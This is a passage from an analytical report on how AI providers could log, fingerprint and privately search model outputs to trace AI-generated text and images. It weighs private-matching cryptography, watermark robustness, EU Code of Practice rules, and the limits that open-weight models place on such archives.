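Fingerprints suit audio well, and music-recognition services have relied on them for years. A typical method finds the strongest frequencies in a recording and hashes the pattern they form over time. Most of that pattern survives compression and background noise. When Kazempourradi and colleagues tested altered recordings, fingerprints found more copies than watermarks did.

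The fingerprint identifies a recording, not the words or the voice. A copy of the Pikesville clip played over a telephone should still match, but a new recording of the same sentences from a different voice generator won't.

A video fingerprint usually combines hashes of many frames, and two videos match when enough of those hashes agree. This method can find a ten-second extract from a longer clip. For video, though, watermarks recognised more altered copies than fingerprints did, so a fingerprint index is less useful. Someone who steals an index of frame hashes also gets many views of the same scene to reconstruct it from.

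#### Text

No text fingerprint is both private and hard to evade. Keyed hashes of word sequences come closest to being private, and they catch copied and lightly edited text. In the earlier example of 100 essays, the archive found 51 that the watermark missed. An index of these hashes would find the 20 of those that students handed in unaltered but miss almost all of the 31 they had rewritten. It would also help the shopping site, because an unaltered 80-word review contains 76 sequences and the Code requires no watermark on a text that short. For a provider whose watermark misses a lot of unaltered text, the index would be a real improvement with little loss of privacy.

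Catching the rewritten essays requires storing either embeddings or codes for single words. Both can detect them nearly as well as a readable archive, but embeddings reveal information about the text to anyone who can use or imitate the model that made them, and codes for single words are only as safe as the key. A provider that stores either should protect it as carefully as the text itself.

The Code suggests logging text verbatim, which is the most exposed form of storage, and text is the medium in which people confide the most. But the Code offers logging only as an example and defines fingerprinting broadly enough to include embeddings, so providers could store those instead. Embeddings would still fail the stricter standard that the Code sets for content people submit for checking, which favours derivatives that hide the meaning. If providers applied that standard to their own stores,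 they could keep only keyed hashes of text, and searches would miss most paraphrases.

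## Whether private matching can work at a large provider's scale

A text index that can detect reworded essays reveals almost as much as the essays themselves, so a provider that wants both detection and privacy needs a way to search the index without exposing it. Private set membership methods show whether an item is in a set while hiding the item, the set, or both. Google has efficiently run an exact-match version over billions of leaked passwords. Finding items that are similar but not identical takes far more computation, and the result of a search always reveals some information.

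### What has to stay hidden, and from whom

Suppose a reporter wants to know whether a chatbot wrote a leaked memo. She doesn't want the provider to read the memo, and the provider doesn't want her to read other people's outputs. Users may also want a registry that the provider can't read after deleting their chats. A method can meet one of these goals without meeting the others.

Thomas, Pullman and colleagues (2019) compared several methods for Google's password check in *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting*. Private information retrieval lets a user fetch a database entry without showing the owner which one, but it doesn't stop the user from seeing other entries. Oblivious transfer also hides the other entries. Private set intersection lets two parties find the items they both hold without learning anything else about each other's lists.

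All three assume that the owner can read its own database. Hiding a registry from the provider requires encrypting it with a key the provider doesn't hold, or holds only in part.

| Method | Hides the query from the provider | Hides the registry from the person asking | Hides the registry from the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information retrieval | Yes | No | No |
| Oblivious transfer | Yes | Yes, except the entry she asked for | No |
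| Private set intersection | Yes | Yes, except items both sides hold | No |
| Search under a jointly held key | Yes, unless the keyholders combine | Yes, except the answer | Yes, unless the keyholders combine |

### Checking passwords against leaked lists

Google's check tells people whether their username and password have leaked together. The company gathered more than 4 billion leaked pairs, leaving 3.36 billion after merging variants of the same username.

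Google first runs each pair through a hash function, which gives a value h. It raises h to a secret power b and files the result in one of 65,536 slices, according to the first two bytes of h. The arithmetic uses an elliptic curve, on which nobody knows a practical way to work out b from the results. When a user logs in to a website, her browser computes h for her own username and password, picks a random number a, and sends Google hᵃ along with the first two bytes of h. Google raises hᵃ to the power b and sends back the result with the whole matching slice. The browser then removes its own power:

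(hᵃ)ᵇ = hᵃᵇ, and undoing a leaves hᵇ

If hᵇ is in the slice, the pair has leaked. Google sees two bytes and a random-looking value, and never learns whether there was a match. The user downloads about 51,000 codes but can't test other guesses against them because she doesn't have b.

Nearly 670,000 people installed the check in its first month and ran it on 21 million logins. Every 1,000 checks cost Google about $0.19, almost all of it for sending the slices, and a typical check took 8.5 seconds. Wright and Mooney (2020) reported in *Protecting Accounts from Credential Stuffing* that Google was building the feature into its Chrome browser.

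The two-byte prefix is a compromise between privacy and cost. Thomas and colleagues estimate that at least 357,000 of the world's username and password pairs share any given two-byte prefix, and that making the prefix one bit shorter would nearly double the cost. Li, Pal and colleagues (2019) showed that even a short prefix can help someone who already knows the username guess the password.

An AI provider could copy this design for exact hashes of whole outputs, though changing one word of an essay would prevent a match. By the earlier estimate, a 30-day store would hold 90 billion answers, so each slice would contain about 1.4 million codes and take up 40 megabytes. At Google's rates, a check would cost about half a cent.

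Hashes of overlapping five-word sequences tolerate small edits, but the two-byte prefixes then no longer protect the searcher's privacy. A 300-word answer contains 296 such sequences. If a teacher submits that answer unchanged, her computer sends 296 prefixes, and all of them match the stored copy. An unrelated answer of the same length would match only one or two by chance. This kind of search requires the provider to link its codes to the answers they came from, so it could tell which answer she was asking about. Hiding this from the provider would take full private information retrieval for every sequence, over an index of about 33 trillion codes.

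### Apple's plan to match photos

In August 2021 Apple proposed a private matching system to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos stored in iCloud, without looking at anyone's other pictures. Child-protection organisations would supply hashes of the known images, and Apple would put a blinded copy of the list on every iPhone. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, the phone would compute the photo's perceptual hash with NeuralHash and attach an encrypted voucher. Apple could open the vouchers only for matching photos, and only once an account had about 30 matches. A reviewer would look at low-resolution copies before Apple reported anyone. The phone's owner would not find out whether anything had matched.

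The cryptography required the two hashes to be identical, so NeuralHash had to provide all the tolerance for edits. If an edit flips each of a hash's 96 bits independently with 5% probability, fewer than 1% of edited copies would keep the same hash, but about 95% would stay within the eight-bit difference that Singhi and colleagues use as their example. At a flip rate of 1%, 38% would still match exactly. Exact matching under encryption takes little computation, but it only works if edits almost never change the hash.

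Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year, but that estimate relied on requiring 30 matches. A teacher checking a single picture can't apply that requirement. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced two different images with the same hash.

The main objection was that a government could order Apple to add other images to the list, such as protest posters. Apple said it would refuse, and would accept only hashes that child-protection organisations in at least two countries had supplied. But Apple had blinded the list, so users could not check what was in it. More than 90 civil society groups asked the company to abandon the plan. Apple postponed it in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. It later said that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings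 for data thieves and could lead to demands for wider surveillance.

An encrypted provenance registry would have the same weakness, since encryption would hide any false entries that the provider had added.

### Why approximate matching costs more

Engineers can extend an exact password check to close variants by also testing each password with a digit added or a capital letter changed. An essay has too many possible paraphrases to test each one, so the search has to measure how similar the query is to the stored entries, usually by comparing embeddings.

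An ordinary search engine saves time by grouping similar embeddings into clusters and searching only the clusters closest to the query. The choice of clusters reveals the subject of the query to the provider. If the reporter's search goes to a cluster full of letters about a hospital merger, the provider can probably tell that her memo is about the merger.

Tiptoe, a private search engine, hides which cluster the user is searching by making the server process every cluster for every query. The user's computer builds a long list of numbers, with the query's embedding in the position of the right cluster and zeros everywhere else, and encrypts the whole list. Homomorphic encryption lets the server multiply this list by its entire database without decrypting anything, and only the user can read the result. *Private Web Search with Tiptoe* (Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues, 2023) reports searching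 360 million web pages this way in 2.7 seconds on 45 servers.

*Wally* (Asi, Boemer and colleagues, 2024), from Apple, gives a weaker privacy guarantee in return for speed. The server sees which clusters people ask about but not who asked. Each device sends its encrypted query through an anonymising service at a random moment, along with a few fake queries to random clusters. The server searches only the requested clusters. In one batch, a single person's query can change the odds of anything the server observes by at most about 10%, except with a tiny probability.

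Most measurements come from collections much smaller than a large provider's store.

| System | Entries | Server computing per query | Data exchanged per query | What the person asking receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiptoe | 360 million | 145 core-seconds | 60 MB | Similarity scores for one cluster |
| Wally | 100 million | 7 core-seconds | 4 MB | Similarity scores for one cluster |
| Panther | 10 million | 23 seconds in total | 318 MB | The closest results |
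| Pacmann | 3.2 million | 0.3 core-seconds | 62 MB | Entries from the database |

*Pacmann* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the server's work low by having each user's device stream the entire database in advance and store 614 megabytes of condensed data from it. The paper reports tests on up to 100 million entries. *Amora* (2026) reduces traffic by storing neighbouring entries together, so one private lookup serves several steps of a search.

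The computing Tiptoe needs for each query grows in proportion to the size of the database. For 90 billion answers, one query would take about 10 core-hours, or 40 cents if a core-hour costs 4 cents. A newspaper could afford to check a few documents a day at that price, but a school system would pay $400,000 to check a million essays.

Wally is more efficient only when many people search at once. Its figures assume batches of 500,000 users, who wait up to six minutes for an answer. With 10,000 users, each would have to send about 130 fake queries with every real one, and the 4 megabytes would grow to nearly 150. The privacy guarantee also weakens with repeated use. By the simplest accounting, if a teacher checks 30 essays in 30 separate batches, the odds can shift by a factor of up to 20, though Asi and colleagues expect a tighter analysis to give a better bound.

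Faster search is also less accurate. Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search*, found that only 44% of a query's ten closest passages were in the one cluster that Tiptoe searches. They had turned off two Tiptoe features that reduce this problem. A paraphrase should be closer to its original than a question is to a relevant passage, so provenance checks might lose less accuracy, but nobody appears to have measured this.

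#### The registry leaks to the person asking

Tiptoe and Wally protect the query but were not built to keep the database secret from users, which is a serious flaw for a provenance registry. Wally returns the similarity between the query and every entry in the cluster. It calculates each score by multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two embeddings and adding the results. Wally's embeddings have 192 numbers, so someone who sends 192 suitably different queries to one cluster gets 192 equations for the 192 unknowns in each stored embedding, and can solve them almost exactly. In the largest test a cluster held about 98,000 entries, so fewer than 200 queries would expose all of them to the inversion attacks on embeddings described earlier.

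The service could prevent this by returning only whether some score passes the threshold. It would have to compare the scores under encryption, which is much harder than adding and multiplying. Panther does extra work of this kind to return only the closest results, which helps explain its 318 megabytes.

### A registry under a jointly held key

The protocol by Singhi and colleagues is the only one here designed to meet all three goals. In their two-party example, the image generator's owner and a regulator each create a key and combine the public parts into one shared key. Anyone can encrypt with the shared key, but decrypting requires both parties. With more parties, the protocol can require a set number of them to decrypt.

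For every image it generates, the provider computes the 96-bit hash, encrypts it with the shared key, signs it and adds it to the registry. A person checking a picture computes and encrypts its hash on her own device. For each registry entry, a server counts the positions where the two hashes differ and tests the count against a threshold such as eight, without decrypting anything. This gives one encrypted bit per entry, and the server merges these into a single encrypted bit that is 1 if any entry matched. The two keyholders each decrypt their part of that bit, and the combined parts show whether there was a match.

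One comparison took 137 milliseconds on a 56-core cloud server and 1.3 seconds on a four-core laptop. At that rate, the server would take 137 seconds to search 1,000 entries and about 4.3 years to search a billion.

Because each comparison is independent, the work can easily be split among machines, and Singhi and colleagues propose spreading it across many parties that don't have to trust one another. A thousand servers would search a billion entries in a day and a half, and 2.3 million servers would do it in a minute. Either way, each query would take about 2.1 million core-hours and cost about $85,000 at 4 cents per core-hour. Specialised hardware that made the computing a thousand times cheaper would reduce that to $85.

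The strangers whose machines are used can't read the hashes, but they can return wrong results. Anyone can encrypt with the shared key, so a dishonest operator could return an encrypted 1 from a single machine and make every photograph look AI-generated. The provider would have to give each part of the registry to several machines and compare their decrypted results, which multiplies the computation.

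A provider can reduce the work by searching only part of the registry. If the provider made 10 million images a day and the person asking knew the date, a search would cost about $850. But she would have to reveal the date, and the provider would have to store dates unencrypted. Sorting the hashes into clusters would save more, but it would reveal what kind of picture she has.

#### Faster designs with different trust

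Kermarrec and colleagues tested a method called EMVP that searched 8.8 million encrypted passages 12 times a second on one server and found about 90% of the closest matches. It makes roughly 2 million encrypted comparisons a second, while the protocol by Singhi and colleagues makes seven. At EMVP's speed, checking a billion entries would take under ten minutes.

The comparison is unfair because EMVP solves an easier problem. In EMVP, one party owns the passages, holds the secret key and makes the queries, while the server only stores and searches the data. In a provenance registry, the provider writes the entries and outsiders query them. If the provider held the key, it could read the registry. If an independent body held it, that body would have to receive every embedding unencrypted to add it. EMVP also reveals to the server which clusters a query uses, and it sends back about 126 megabytes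 of encrypted scores. It would suit a provider that wants to rent storage from a cloud company without letting that company read the index.

Singhi and colleagues outline a second design that replaces the encrypted registry with secret sharing. A protected part of the provider's hardware computes each image's hash and splits it into pieces, which go to several independent organisations. No single organisation can read a hash, but together they can compare it with a query. Worldcoin, a company that identifies people by their irises, uses a similar method to compare the iris codes of millions of people. Singhi and colleagues concede that such methods are generally faster than their encrypted design. However, the organisations have to exchange data throughout every search, and they can read everything if they collude.

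In that design the organisations can also prove publicly that a match exists. Proving that there is no match takes much more computation, because the proof has to cover every entry. A company that wants to show a court that its system did not make an image needs a proof that there is no match.

### What the answer gives away

Even a perfect protocol has to tell the teacher whether the essay matched, so anyone who can submit an essay can also submit a guess at the text of someone else's output. In the earlier example of dismissal notices with fixed wording, a manager's colleague who suspects that one employee has lost her job could try every working day in a year as the date on the notice with only 250 queries.

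Loose matching makes a freely worded complaint easier to guess, but it makes a match on a dismissal notice less useful, because the same template with another employee's name would also match.

Thomas and colleagues treat guessing as a central threat and slow it down with a hash function, Argon2, that takes about 0.7 seconds and 256 megabytes of memory per guess. Trying all 1.25 million possible dismissal notices would keep one processor core busy for ten days, but trying 250 would take only three minutes. The provider has to run the same hash for each entry. Hashing three billion answers a day would occupy about 24,000 cores, which a large company could afford, but hashing every five-word sequence in them would take about 9 million. An embedding search can't use this defence because hashing destroys the similarity between texts that the search relies on.

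#### Vetted users and limits on queries

Krishna and colleagues would restrict searches to trusted people such as teachers. This keeps out casual snoops, but a headteacher with access could still use a search to find out which member of staff drafted an anonymous complaint.

A cap on queries works better against long lists of guesses than against a few good ones. A teacher with six classes of 30 might reasonably need 200 checks a week, but someone could use the same 200 checks to test most of the dates on which a colleague could have lost her job.

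The EU Code may rule out caps on requests for the people most likely to use the service. The text published by the European Commission requires signatories to give schools, the media, researchers, police and several other groups free access to their detection tools "without any restriction on the volume of requests". The rule was written with marks in mind, and it is unclear whether a log search would count as part of the detection tool. If it does, a provider could not limit how often these groups search, though it could still verify who they are, since the Code allows access controls for expert users of text detectors.

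Private matching also makes misuse harder to spot. A provider that can read queries would notice 250 nearly identical dismissal letters from one account. If it can't read them, it can only count each account's queries, and Wally's anonymising service prevents even that. One remedy is to give each verified school a weekly supply of anonymous tokens and require one for every query. The provider can check that a token is genuine without knowing which school received it.

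#### Yes-or-no answers and added noise

A yes or no reveals much less than a score, but repeated answers can still reveal a stored hash. Suppose someone can submit any hash and has an image whose hash is within eight bits of a stored one, close enough to count as a match. They flip bits until the answer changes from yes to no, then undo the last flip, which leaves them exactly eight bits away. From there they flip each of the 96 bits on its own. The answer is yes if the original bit was wrong and no if it was right. They can recover the exact stored hash in about 110 queries.

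Singhi and colleagues' second design would make this harder, because the person asking has to prove that the hash comes from a real image they have. A similar proof for text wouldn't help, since anyone can type out a guess.

Adding noise to the answers doesn't help either. If the service gave the wrong answer 1% of the time, a yes would still be 99 times as likely for a stored text as for one that isn't stored, so someone testing guesses would learn almost as much as without the noise. To limit that ratio to about 1.1, the level that Wally guarantees for queries, the service would have to give the wrong answer 47.5% of the time. Wally avoids this problem because its noise consists of fake queries, which hide the real ones without changing any result.

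### The privacy of submitted content

The reporter with the leaked memo depends on how the provider handles what she sends. The Code lets signatories publish a specification or downloadable software for checking watermarks and signed metadata, which would let her check the memo on her own computer. She can't search a log that way unless the provider gives out the index.

When a tool requires an upload, the Code requires the provider to delete the content immediately, a rule it calls "zero retention". This protects the reporter against later leaks and court orders, because the provider has no copy to lose or hand over. Before deletion, signatories must keep the content confidential and use it only for detection. The rule also stops the provider from keeping past queries to look for a pattern of guesses.

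WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that signatories who choose to use fingerprinting or logging must do so in a secure and privacy-preserving way, but that the Code doesn't explain in detail how. Sending a blinded hash, as Google's password check does, would let a provider answer an exact-match query without receiving the text. An encrypted embedding offers the same protection for similarity searches, with the overhead shown in the table. Both protect the reporter better than a promise to delete the text, because the reporter doesn't have to trust the provider to keep that promise.

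Companies that run independent detectors set their own data storage policies. GPTZero's *Are you storing data from API calls?* states that the company does not by default store documents that other software sends to its detector, but does store what people enter on its website and uses it in aggregate to improve the service. A university that connects its own system therefore gets better privacy protection than a teacher who pastes an essay into the web page.

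A teacher who doesn't know which company's system wrote an essay may have to send it to every provider in turn, exposing it to more companies. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a standard connection, a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use, or a shared detection service. A signpost would spare the teacher most of these uploads, but paraphrasing the essay will usually remove it. She would still have to ask each provider separately to search its logs.

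## What open-weight models leave outside any log

If a student generates an essay with an open-weight model on his own laptop, a teacher can't detect it by asking every provider to search its logs. The student can download the model's parameters, also called weights, and run them offline with a free program, so no company has the output to log. The program may save the conversation on the laptop, where police could find it if they seized the machine, but nobody can use the essay to find the laptop.

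A watermark like Claude's doesn't help either, because the provider's servers add it while picking each word. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who downloads the weights also chooses the code that picks the words, and can leave out the watermarking step.

### Local copies, hosted copies and companies that offer both

Many people use open-weight models without running them on their own computers. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, has a trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes at that size and fits on an ordinary laptop. Students who run models at home therefore use small ones, and people who want the strongest open models usually send their prompts to a hosting company.

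A hosting company handles every prompt and answer, so it could keep an archive just as OpenAI could. But several companies may host the same model, and each archive would cover only its own company's outputs, so the teacher would have to ask them all.

Some companies, including DeepSeek and Mistral, sell access to a model and also publish its weights. Suppose such a company archived its outputs and found an exact match for a 600-word essay. The match would show that the company's service had generated those words. A copy of the model running elsewhere would almost never produce the same 600 words at ordinary settings, which pick words partly at random. But a user can set the model to always take the most likely word, and two copies will then usually give the same answer to the same prompt.

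A near match is weaker evidence. Jiang and colleagues found that a model usually gives very similar answers to the same request, so an essay from a downloaded copy may closely resemble an archived answer that a stranger received. A teacher who found the match would be right that the model wrote the essay, but police who asked whose account the archived answer came from would get the stranger's name.

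If a company searches its log and finds no match, it can show that the text probably did not come through its own service, but not that its model didn't write it. Suppose a court thinks it equally likely that the model did or did not write a long, unaltered passage. If the model runs only on the company's servers, finding no match in a complete log would nearly rule the model out. If half of what the model writes comes from copies run elsewhere, the chance that it wrote the passage falls only from one in two to one in three.

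### How much use goes to open-weight models

The most detailed usage data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of competing models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, found that open-weight models handled about a third of traffic by late 2025. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share*, a compilation of OpenRouter's daily figures for the ten largest labs, puts the open-weight share at 40% in March 2026 and 60% in mid-June. In July, the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

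OpenRouter handles little of the AI use that a teacher cares about. TBPN Digest (2026) points out that people who use Gemini, Claude and other consumer apps bypass it, as do the AI summaries in Google's search results. Counting tokens also gives more weight to a program that reads whole folders of code than to a student who asks one question.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox and promotes open source software, also estimates that open models account for about a third of real-world use. According to Carey, in *Mozilla Report*, its report analyses the same 100-trillion-token dataset, so the estimate is not independent support.

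Surveys of companies give much lower figures. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, found that open models ran 13% of companies' AI workloads in mid-2025, down from 19% six months earlier. Aigazine reports a later figure of 11%.

| What the figure measures | Open-weight share | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' AI workloads, 2025 | 11% to 13% | Private users, and the growth of 2026 |
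| Tokens through OpenRouter, late 2025 | About 33% | Chatbot apps and models on people's own machines |
| Tokens through OpenRouter, June 2026, ten largest labs | About 60% | The same, and smaller labs |

None of these figures includes text that private users generate at home. For student essays, the share is probably nearer the bottom of the range, because a well-known chatbot app is the easiest tool for most students.

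Quality is no longer much of a reason to avoid open models. NeuronFeed reports that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, while Claude Opus 5, the leader at the time, scored 61. The gap was larger on long tasks. Carey reports that GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model 67.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well AI agents do technical work on a computer. These scores date from around mid-2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the gap may be wider in December.

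The gap hardly matters for a 600-word essay on the First World War, though, because small models that run on a laptop have been able to write a passable one for a couple of years.

### What this does to an archive's value

The first factor in the earlier formula for how much AI text an archive catches is the share made by logging providers, and it falls as the open-weight share grows. The table assumes that every closed provider logs, that no host of open models does, and that the teacher checks within the retention period.

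| Open-weight share of the text | Caught if unaltered | Caught if paraphrased, 80% match rate | Caught if paraphrased, 50% match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 87% | 70% | 44% |
| 33% | 67% | 54% | 34% |
| 60% | 40% | 32% | 20% |

These are upper limits, since closed providers don't have to log and their users may opt out. But logging by hosting companies could recover much of the loss. If they all logged, and people's own machines produced only a tenth of the text, the combined archives would catch 90% of unaltered text and 72% or 45% of paraphrased text, regardless of the open-weight share.

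Logging is less useful when a provider's answers make up only a small part of the world's AI text, but it reduces privacy just as much, because the provider still stores the same number of answers.

### What the EU rules ask of open-weight models

The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its rules, but not from Article 50. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) therefore treat a company that publishes a complete open-source chatbot or image generator like any other provider, so the company has to mark the output. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

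Article 50 does not cover a company that publishes only a model, because a model is a component of a system, not a system. The guidelines encourage such companies to build in marking where this is proportionate and feasible. For general-purpose models with what the Act calls systemic risk, marking may also be among the safety measures the developer must take. If another company builds a chatbot on the model and offers it under its own name, that company must mark the output.

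The Act does not require the student to disclose anything, because it exempts purely personal, non-professional use from the obligations of deployers, meaning those who use an AI system. The European Commission's examples include students who write their homework with AI and people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media.

The Code of Practice that the European Commission published in June similarly places few demands on open models. It encourages model developers to build watermarking into the model and to offer a detector before release, but requires neither. Signatories normally have to forbid users to remove metadata marks, but for open-source releases a note in the documentation is enough.

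The Code also excuses signatories from keeping a private signing key secret where this is impossible, as when a program signs images on the user's own computer and needs the key there. Anyone who extracts the key could then sign a genuine photograph as AI-generated. The optional logging clause covers only the signatory's own system, not copies that other people run.

The Code's first draft would have required signatories that release open-weight models to encode a mark in the weights during training. The second draft dropped this requirement, and WITNESS asked for its return in *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice*. WITNESS also wanted people who train a model further to preserve the mark where feasible, and platforms that distribute models to make sure each model keeps or gains a mark.

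WITNESS accepted that heavy retraining can remove such marks but argued that "imperfect friction is still friction". Its main concern was that individual and informal users of open weights have no obligations at any point. It said motivated disinformation actors operate in this gap, but gave no figures. The final Code did not restore the requirement.

### Watermarks trained into the weights

A developer can build a watermark into a model's weights, so that ordinary word selection produces watermarked text and there is no separate watermarking step to skip. The developer can do this through distillation, training a model on text from a watermarked version until it picks up the same word preferences, or by editing the weights directly.

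Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, edit only the last layer. At each step, a model condenses the preceding text into a list of numbers h, and the last layer, a table of numbers U, turns h into a score for every possible next word. The developer publishes U + ΔW in place of U, so every downloaded copy computes

scores = (U + ΔW)h = Uh + ΔWh

The extra term ΔWh favours a set of "green" words. Which words are green depends on the meaning of the preceding text, so a paraphrase tends to favour many of the same ones. To check a text of T tokens, the developer calculates how much more likely each token is under the published model than under the original, and averages the logarithms:

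score = (1/T) × Σ log(p_published / p_original)

Only someone who has the original U can run this check. If U were public, anyone could subtract it from the published layer to get ΔW and remove the mark. The method therefore can't protect a model whose weights are already public, and unmarked copies of those models will remain available.

Bakshi and colleagues compared OpenStamp with three other methods on Llama-2-7B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Compression shrinks a model to fit in less memory. For the further training, they used a public set of instructions and answers, the kind used to turn a text predictor into an assistant. The table shows the percentage of texts each method detected at a 1% false positive rate.

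| Method | Unaltered | After 4-bit compression | After further training: news text | After further training: answers to instructions | Text paraphrased, model unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 69.9 | 90.7 |
| Unremovable (fixed word preferences) | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 70.7 | 72.4 |
| Distilled watermark | 98.6 | 97.6 | 95.2 | 9.0 | 60.2 |
| GaussMark (random changes to some weights) | 84.6 | 85.4 | 77.5 | 30.1 | 55.0 |

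The best methods missed three in ten answers to instructions, the kind of text closest to what a student would hand in. The Unremovable watermark always favours the same words, so an attacker can work out which ones they are. Xue and colleagues add that it stores these word preferences in a part that most open models lack, so the mark is easy to find and delete.

OpenMark trains the model and its detector together. In the paper proposing the method, it detected 92% of unaltered texts from LLaMA3-8B at a 1% false positive rate. Detection fell to 43% after 300 steps of further training on maths problems and to 17% after 1,500 steps. Averaging the marked weights equally with those of the unmarked original reduced detection to 28%. Earlier methods detected at most 22%, 8% and 14% in the same three tests. An attacker would not normally have the unmarked original, so the averaging test is harsher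 than most developers would face.

The figures for OpenStamp and OpenMark come from different models and training data, so they don't show which method is better. Both papers found that further training damages the watermark far more than compression does. A student who only downloads and compresses a model would leave the watermark intact.

Rewriting the text is easier than retraining the model. One paraphrase by another small model cut OpenMark's detection to 32%, and three paraphrases cut it to 17%, the same reduction that 1,500 steps of training caused.

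*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) concluded that none of the methods available early that year was durable. But *MarkTune* (2025), which improves GaussMark by further training, reports detection close to that of watermarks added during generation and strong resistance to changes in the weights. Xue and colleagues point out, however, that GaussMark needs the original prompt to check a text. If MarkTune inherits that requirement, a teacher couldn't use it on an essay generated on a student's laptop, because nobody has a log of the student's prompts.

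A mark in the weights would help companies that both sell access to a model and publish it. If the detector found the mark in a text and the archive held no match, the text probably came from a copy running elsewhere. The company would have to run the marked version on its own servers too. Xue and colleagues marked three models separately, and each detector caught about 91% to 92% of its own model's text while flagging at most 1.3% of the text from the other two.

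### Whether logging drives people to other models

A student who knows that ChatGPT keeps a searchable copy of every answer can use something else, and so can a blackmailer or a patient who doesn't want her questions stored. If careful people leave, the archive mostly records those who had nothing to hide or didn't know about it. Switching takes little skill, since the student can, without installing anything, open the website of a chatbot that keeps no archive for teachers to search.

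Open-weight models reduce an archive's coverage in the cases where it is most useful. In the earlier example of 100 essays, half of them rewritten, the archive caught 51 that the watermark missed. If half of the students who rewrite their essays switched to a model outside the archive, the archive would add only about 35. If all of them switched, it would add 20, all unaltered essays that a stronger watermark could catch, and the provider would still be storing everyone else's conversations.

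Many people who misuse AI still choose the easiest tool, even when they have good reason to be careful. The dark-web suspect in the Homeland Security case told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and the Denver teenagers used Google. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. He could have run an open model, but presumably wanted the most capable tool.

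The cases that investigators and providers find can't show how common offline use is, because they involve people who stayed on logged services. But the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks images of child sexual abuse, reported in 2023 that offenders were generating such images with open models on their own computers. Hosted services refuse these requests, so these offenders would have had to go elsewhere even without logging.

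The growth of open models is weak evidence that people are trying to avoid logs. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists privacy and control among the reasons for choosing open models but also attributes a significant share of the growth to cost. Axios describes companies moving to Chinese models because they are cheaper. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that cheaper tokens cut what OpenRouter earns per token by about 60% while Chinese open models grew to more than half of its traffic. Developers who use OpenRouter also send their prompts through other companies' servers, which someone trying to avoid logs would be unlikely to do.

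The May 2025 court order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats gave privacy-minded users a reason to leave, but the usage figures don't isolate its effect. Chinese open models began to gain ground on OpenRouter in the middle of that year, when cheaper and better ones were also coming out. The companies in Menlo's surveys moved away from open models over 2025. This is weak evidence about private users, because a business worried about storage could get a zero-retention contract, which the order did not affect.

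Logging may lead some people to ask fewer questions rather than switch to another model. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped immediately after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Reading those articles was legal, and most readers were presumably students, journalists or curious people. If chatbot users react similarly, logging would discourage some people from asking about an illness or a violent partner, without making it easier to catch a student who uses an open model.
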